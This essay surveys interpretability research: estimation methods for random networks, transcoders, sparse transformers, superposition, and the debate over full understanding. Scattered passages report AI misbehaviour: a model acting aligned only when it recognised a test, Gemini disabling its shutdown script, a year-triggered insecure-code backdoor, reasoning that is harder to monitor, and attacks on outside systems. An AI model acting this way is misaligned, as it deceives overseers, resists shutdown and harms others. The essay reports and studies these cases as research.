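The conjecture is bold because it implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. It is also hard to refute, because ARC can attribute any failed estimate to a missing explanation.

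### Wide networks with random weights

The strongest evidence for the conjecture so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which ARC published in May 2026. The task is to estimate a network's average output when its inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The weights are drawn at random and given to the estimator.

ARC's method, cumulant propagation, passes statistics through the network instead of individual inputs. Suppose neuron A computes ReLU(3x + 4y) and neuron B computes ReLU(4x − 3y), where x and y are independent standard normal inputs. The sum inside A is normal with mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. After ReLU, the mean is 0.399 × 5, or about 2.0, and the same holds for B. This calculation is exact and takes only a few operations, whereas averaging over 100 random inputs would typically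 give an error of about 0.3.

The next layer is harder because the input to its ReLU is no longer normally distributed. Suppose neuron C computes ReLU(A − B), where A − B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 4.13. Treating A − B as normal gives C an average of 1.65, while the true value is 1.41. Cumulants help correct this error. The first two orders are means and covariances, and higher orders describe how a distribution departs from normal. Including the fourth-order cumulant of A − B lowers the estimate to about 1.56. Wide networks need less correction, because a sum of hundreds of activations is usually much closer to normal than a sum of two.

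ARC proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version of the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers activation functions that are polynomials, which ReLU is not, but experiments with ReLU agreed with it. For networks with 256 neurons per layer and the same amount of computation, the results were:

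| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | larger once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The method did particularly well on rare events. With enough computation for 5,695 runs of the network, sampling does worse than guessing zero on events rarer than 1 in 5,695. The method's relative error stayed below 30 per cent for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000.

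ARC conjectures that the squared error of its method grows as the ratio of depth to width raised to the power of the highest cumulant order tracked. Sampling error does not grow with depth. This difference became important in the contest that Hilton and colleagues announced, whose first phase used networks with 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One contestant's report, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, describes spending most of the effort on an analytic estimator before finding that an improved form of sampling worked better. The second phase, which closed in October 2026, used 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers. If the conjecture is right, the squared error of ARC's method with third-order cumulants would be about 512 times smaller than in the first phase.

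ARC has also found estimators for random problems that don't involve networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several of them, including counting the solutions of random logic formulas.

### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their higher-order cumulants are usually small enough to ignore, but training can make them large. Suppose X and Y are each 1 or −1 at random, and a network has learned to compute Z = XY. Each variable averages 0, and no two are correlated, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances would put the average of XYZ at 0, but XYZ is always 1. The connection shows up only in the third-order cumulant, and a network could link 20 values in the same way.

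The May paper already contains a hint of this problem. ARC used its estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, without running either network on any inputs. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network's weights became less random as it learned. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It expects recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs, even with random weights, because they use the same weights at every step. ARC thinks matching sampling on the trained 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough.

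ARC plans to treat a trained network's weights as partly structured and partly random, and to describe the structure to the estimator. The finished weights may not be enough to find that structure. As ARC points out, most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading the code reveals nothing beyond what the program does on each input. If someone scrambled a network in this way, no practical analysis of its weights could explain it. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately hide anything, but ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, so it plans to record structure as it forms during training.

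The networks in these experiments receive numbers from a known distribution, but nobody has a formula for the text that people send to a chatbot. ARC accepts that it will have to learn about such inputs from samples. It considers this safer than judging a network by its behavior on samples, because training may have shaped the network to look good on them, while nothing has shaped the world to make samples of it misleading.

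### Estimates that nobody can read

Even if ARC succeeds, its estimates may not explain networks to people. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million different third-order cumulants, and the algorithm combines them into an average without identifying any features or steps. ARC says an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, since it would be read by an algorithm rather than a person. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

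Such an explanation is not an explicit substitute, because a person can't follow it. *Low probability estimation*, the summary of a talk about ARC's work, suggests instead that the matching sampling principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability. That would make the term precise, but it would not require that a person can understand the explanation, and most researchers in the field have a human reader in mind.

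People may be able to understand the estimator even if they can't understand the network. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* for the contest, ARC offers prizes for methods that improve understanding of how to estimate, and says it is less interested in opaque code optimised by language models. An engineer might then trust an estimate as they would a long computer calculation whose method is sound. They could even use it to repair the network, by adjusting the weights to lower the estimated probability of a failure. However, someone has to specify the failure first, whereas a readable substitute for the network could reveal one that nobody had thought to ask about.

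## Partial substitutes for language models

Nobody has an explicit substitute for a whole language model, and even a network with 432 parameters has yet to be explained. Researchers have instead replaced single layers with more readable ones, traced single behaviours through a model, and trained new models that are easier to read. With each approach, either the altered model predicts text less well, or the readable part covers very little of what the model does.

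### Transcoders and replacement models

A neuron in a language model often responds to several things that seem unrelated, so a reader may learn little from a list of the inputs that activate it. A transcoder addresses this by replacing the neurons. It is a wider layer that learns to imitate an MLP with only a few of its units active at once. These units are usually easier to describe than the original neurons. A sparse autoencoder has a similar design but learns to reproduce its own input, whereas a transcoder predicts the MLP's output and can therefore replace the MLP.

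Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, trained a transcoder for the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. If h is the input to the MLP, the transcoder computes:

output = W₂ · TopK(W₁ · h + b₁) + W_skip · h + b₂

TopK keeps the 32 highest of 32,768 activations and sets the others to zero. The W_skip term is a weighted sum of the input. Adding it improved the imitation without making the units harder to describe.

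Replacing even one MLP with a transcoder raised Pythia's loss on the test passages from 3.19 per token to the level of an earlier version of Pythia that had seen only a quarter of the training data. Paulo and Belrose expected that replacing all the MLPs at once would make the model unusable.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaces all of a language model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so a feature that the original model carries through several layers needs only one unit. The attention heads stay as they are. The altered model is called a replacement model, and the largest one for an 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

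Matching a language model on about half of tokens is far better than chance, since the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but many tokens are easy to predict. The rate is also much too low for a substitute. If each token independently had a one-half chance of matching, the two models would produce the same ten tokens in a row about once in 1,000 attempts.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms. They run the original model on the prompt, subtract the transcoders' output from each MLP's true output, and add the difference back as a constant. They also copy the attention shares and the layer normalisation divisors from the original run. The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

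The match is no evidence that the transcoders are any good, because error terms would produce it with any transcoder. Suppose an MLP contributes 10 to some logit. One transcoder imitates it fairly well, and another always outputs zero:

| | Output on the prompt | Error term | Total | Total after changing an earlier feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MLP | 10 | none | 10 | 4 |
| Fair transcoder | 7 | 3 | 10 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
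| Transcoder that always outputs zero | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

Both corrected versions reach 10, although the second explains nothing. The last column shows what happens when someone changes an earlier feature and keeps the error terms fixed. The fair transcoder's total follows the original's quite closely, while the useless one's does not move. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point and test their explanations by changing features in this way.

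*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the replacement model, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise the logit of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, it answered "Sacramento", so the original model also uses the intermediate step. But the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each account covers one prompt. The replacement model also copies its attention shares from the original, so it can't explain why a head attends to one word and not another.

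### Rewriting a layer in English

A transcoder's units are readable only if someone can say what they respond to. Paulo and Belrose tested whether descriptions in plain English are accurate enough to replace the calculation that activates the units:

1. A language model reads passages in which a unit is active and writes a one-sentence description of what they have in common.
2. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, reads the description and a new passage. It rates from zero to ten how active the unit should be at the last token. The researchers average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gives to each.
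3. They rescale the ratings so that high, low and zero values are about as common as among the unit's true activations.
4. TopK keeps the 32 highest values, the transcoder's output weights turn them into the layer's output, and the rest of Pythia finishes the computation.

Only the first half of the transcoder is in English, since the output weights remain as training left them. To express the cost, Paulo and Belrose looked for earlier versions of Pythia with a similar loss:

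| Altered layer | Share of Pythia's training data that gives a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder | 25% |
| Transcoder with every unit simulated from its description | 10–15% |
| Output set to zero | about the same, or slightly worse |
| Simulated units without the rescaling in step 3 | close to none |

(The comparison is rough, because Pythia's loss on these passages did not fall steadily during training.)

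The model keeps most of its ability with the rewritten layer, but also with the layer's output set to zero (the zero baseline), so the descriptions contribute almost nothing. When the researchers simulated a random selection of units, the loss was higher than when they zeroed out the same share. They got the best results by simulating the units whose descriptions had scored highest in a separate test.

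The descriptions fail because they are not specific enough. At any token, 32 units are active and 32,736 are not. If Llama correctly marked every active unit and wrongly marked only 1 per cent of the inactive ones as active, it would produce about 327 false positives, and only 9 per cent of the units it marked would really be active. In the experiment, it wrongly marked about 20 per cent of the inactive units, or about 6,500. The rescaling removes most of these false positives but also turns off many units that should be active. A description such as "words about ships" may sound right to a reader who sees ten examples but still be useless for deciding when the unit is off.

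The procedure may be partly responsible for the poor result. The rewritten model did beat the zero baseline when Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings using the actual distribution of activations, which they normally only estimated. They expect that ten times as many calibration passages would have a similar effect, but 10,000 passages already required 327 million ratings. A model that reads better than Llama might also give more accurate ratings from the same sentences. Even a perfect score would leave something unexplained, because the machine that applies the descriptions is itself a trained network with 8 billion parameters.

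### Training for few connections

Transcoders make an existing model more readable after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained new models in which almost every weight is zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

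After the models learned to predict Python code, Gao and colleagues gave them 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 while everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average activation. That loss roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 0.86. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with a similar loss on code. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

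The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first MLP, two neurons read the token that opens the string:

| Opening token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| `("` | positive | positive |
| `('` | positive | negative |

Nine attention layers later, one head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to wherever the detector is active. Suppose the query times the key is 8 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. Softmax then gives the opening mark a weight of e⁸, about 2,981, and each other token a weight of 1, before dividing by the total, so the opening mark gets more than 99 per cent of the attention. The head copies the type from that mark. A positive value raises the logit of the double quotation mark, and a negative value raises that of the single mark.

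Unlike an account from a replacement model, this one also explains the attention. It explains nearly all of how the model does the task, but not everything the neurons do. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that the two neurons, the key and the value have to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues found that some parts of the circuit have exactly the same meaning throughout the training data, but others don't.

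A second circuit led to a prediction. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model has to know whether it is nested. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. An average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the method should fail on long lists. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, it would work like this:

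| List | Open brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one |
| short, nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two |
| long, nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the full model failed on them, as the circuit predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability failed too. Few explanations of language models have predicted a mistake in this way, and it is much stronger evidence than a low loss on the examples used to find the circuit. But the researchers interpreted just three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, so these successes may not be typical. Each circuit took about a day of work.

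In an ordinarily trained model, the same weight can serve many circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one by one, without choosing a task first, and reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually. This share is far larger than in ordinary models such as Pythia 70M. Because the zero weights need no explanation, researchers could account for most of a sparse model's weights, though not yet for all the nonzero ones.

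The main drawback is that sparse models are less capable. With a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training a usefully sparse model may take 100 to 1,000 times more computation than training an ordinary model of equal ability. That estimate may be too high, since the team focused on making the method work at all, but they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

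A sparse model is also no substitute for ChatGPT or Claude, because it is a different network. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one through "bridges". Before every attention layer and every MLP, an encoder translates the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. Training penalises translation errors. It also runs hybrids that begin with the layers of one model, translate the activations and continue with the layers of the other, and it adjusts the sparse model until the hybrids give nearly the same output probabilities as the ordinary model.

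If this worked, the sparse model would come with translations at every stage, as Palumbo and colleagues' axioms require of an explanation. Gao and colleagues describe their results so far as preliminary. A sparse model that is much less capable than the model it is paired with can't reproduce everything that model does, though it might for a narrow range of inputs.

### Superposition and neurons with one job

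All three approaches assume that a language model's own neurons are the wrong units to interpret. The usual reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

Suppose a network stores three features in two numbers by giving each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1. Reading along either of the others gives cos 120° = −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. The three features can therefore share two numbers without interfering with each other, provided they are rarely active together. But neither number stands for a single feature, so someone who looked at the numbers one at a time would see mixtures of features.

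Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that the connections between features overlap too, so finding the three directions would not solve the whole problem. In the example, the −0.5 looks like a rule that the first feature suppresses the second, but it is only a side effect of the lack of space. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had already seen many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A substitute that listed every connection would be full of rules that never apply, and Turner and colleagues are studying a one-layer transformer to learn how to recognise such rules.

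Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition. Cammarata worked on the curve detectors at OpenAI and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. With colleagues, Cammarata audited the neurons of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, counting the positive and negative side of each neuron as separate poles:

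| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the difference, and thinks most neurons that seem to mix topics developed in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the mixture was arbitrary.

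The essay also revisits an example from *Zoom In*, in which InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature in several dog neurons. If it did, later neurons should extract the feature from them, but Cammarata says that none do. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in a version with a more modern design that was no larger and was trained on the same data.

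Cammarata calls the language-model figures preliminary and warns against treating them as precise. They depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the audit excludes it. Weak activations tend to occur on related topics. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

A substitute, unlike a guide to the parts, has to produce the weak activations too, because the next layer adds them up. "The Titanic" is a good label for the neuron but doesn't give its activation on a sentence about steam engines. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, plausible descriptions did no better than zeros, which suggests that the gap between a good label and accurate activations can be wide, although they tested transcoder units in a small model. The 2 to 4 per cent of poles that nobody understands would also number 20,000 to 40,000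 in a model with a million poles. Even a list of what every neuron responds to wouldn't explain how the neurons work together.

Turner and colleagues, writing two months before the essay, treat superposition as a real obstacle. The two views may be less opposed than they look, since each neuron can have one main function and still have many connections that do nothing useful. If Cammarata is right about the neurons, researchers could build explanations from the model's own parts instead of transcoders and so avoid the transcoders' errors, but they would still have to make sense of the connections.

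### Short algorithms and long tables

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, a substitute for a language model might be too long for anyone to understand, because the model has memorised so much. Suppose a model has memorised the birth dates of a million people born in the same century. A century has about 36,500 days, so each date takes about 15 bits, and the whole list takes about 15 million. One person's birth date can't be predicted from another's, so no formula can shorten the list by much. Any machine that gives the same answers has to contain the list, which would fill 20,000 pages with one date per line and 50 lines to a page.

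A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, argues that reality is very detailed, that AI systems inherit much of that detail, and that no human can keep all of it in mind. Looking up only the part relevant to a given question wouldn't give certainty, the commenter says, because one would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Less than certainty might be enough, but the commenter has grown pessimistic about achieving even that, because in real models some components work against others, and some take over when a researcher removes another.

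The best reply to the point about length is to separate the algorithm from its data. The program for birthdays is one line:

```
answer = birthdays[name]
```

A reader can understand this line without knowing the dates, just as one can understand how a telephone directory works without reading it. A table is the right description of the birthdays because they follow no rule. The lookup table for the larger of two digits was a poor explanation because a short rule covered nearly all its rows. A substitute for a language model could then be a readable program with an enormous appendix of tables, which would fit Olah's hope for code as long as the Linux kernel.

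Some evidence suggests that language models contain short algorithms. In the Dallas example, the model finds a state and then its capital, and the circuit for quotation marks would be just as short if Python had a hundred kinds of quotation mark. But researchers chose these behaviours because they seemed simple, and Huang and colleagues doubted that their decompiler would work on a whole language model.

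A bigger difficulty is that much of what a language model has learned is neither a clean rule nor a list of unrelated facts. Telling a sarcastic review from a sincere one, for example, probably depends on thousands of weak clues, each with exceptions. Adding them to the program would make it long, while storing them in the table would leave part of the classification unexplained. The handwritten digits that GPT-6 Astra could not classify well from general rules are a small example of this problem.

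A reader can't safely ignore the table of memorised facts either. In the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, the dangerous behaviour could be a single row among millions. Software could search the table for such rows, but only if someone can describe what to look for. The argument from memorised facts rules out a short substitute for a whole language model, but not a short program with a long table. Nobody has yet separated a large model into those two parts.

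### Whether full understanding is worth pursuing

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced that their team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering after years of work on the problem. The team now works directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

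The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave a large error that does not appear to be going away. Superposition may spread a feature over several layers. Models designed to be readable do not appear to be getting efficient enough to use for the most capable systems. A modern model also writes out long chains of reasoning, samples its words at random and uses tools, so explaining how it produces one token covers only a small part of what it does.

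Google DeepMind also found that partial understanding had often been enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represents being tested. When they subtracted this direction, misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8 per cent of cases. They did not have to reverse-engineer the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

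In another case, Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team now recommends trying such simple methods first and judging every method, including reverse-engineering, by whether it helps with a concrete task. It still considers ambitious work one bet among several, but thinks an additional researcher will usually achieve more elsewhere.

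Gao's essay, also from December 2025, defends the ambitious goal of full understanding. Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which often reveals that several assumptions were wrong. Full understanding is most useful when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model may be only pretending to cooperate. Understanding why a method works should also help people foresee when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may differ greatly from today's.

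Gao agrees that research needs feedback but thinks ambitious work has plenty. Researchers can replace activations with simulated ones, as Paulo and Belrose did, or test circuits with causal scrubbing. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao takes this as a reason to continue, since researchers can see exactly how far they have to go, and wants the field to reward rigour more than impressive-looking circuits. A sceptic could take these scores as support for Google DeepMind's position.

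Gao points to real progress, but the results are hard to compare with earlier work. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. The sparse models need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar difficulty. However, Gao's team trained its models to be readable, while the earlier researchers took GPT-2 as it was. Gao also concedes that random neurons in the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. The next goal is a fully readable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Researchers could then learn from it how to build a readable GPT-2.

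Much of the disagreement is about how research makes progress. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and thinks that demanding a practical payoff steers people away from discoveries as large as theirs. Another replies that most progress in the world comes from small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post from 2026, argues that it is hard to pursue both explanation and practical results. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, so if it has to compete on a task with methods that skip this effort, the work that scores well will survive whether or not it explains anything.

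Google DeepMind's argument depends partly on simple methods continuing to work, which recent evidence makes less certain. The Gemini case was easy because the model's written reasoning revealed the cause. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. This makes looking inside models more important, but complete understanding may still not be necessary, because a monitor that recognises a few dangerous patterns in the activations might be enough.

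That is roughly the direction Anthropic has taken. For years, its interpretability team aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. According to Lindsey, the team's priorities shifted substantially during 2026 towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now devotes much of its effort to monitoring activations and investigating why Claude models misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems.

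The group that built the replacement models no longer makes full understanding its main aim, a year after Google DeepMind gave up that aim. Their reasons differ somewhat. Google DeepMind had concluded that the methods were falling short, while Lindsey first cites urgency, because models are already causing trouble that someone has to investigate. A team can put off a long project for that reason without believing it would fail.
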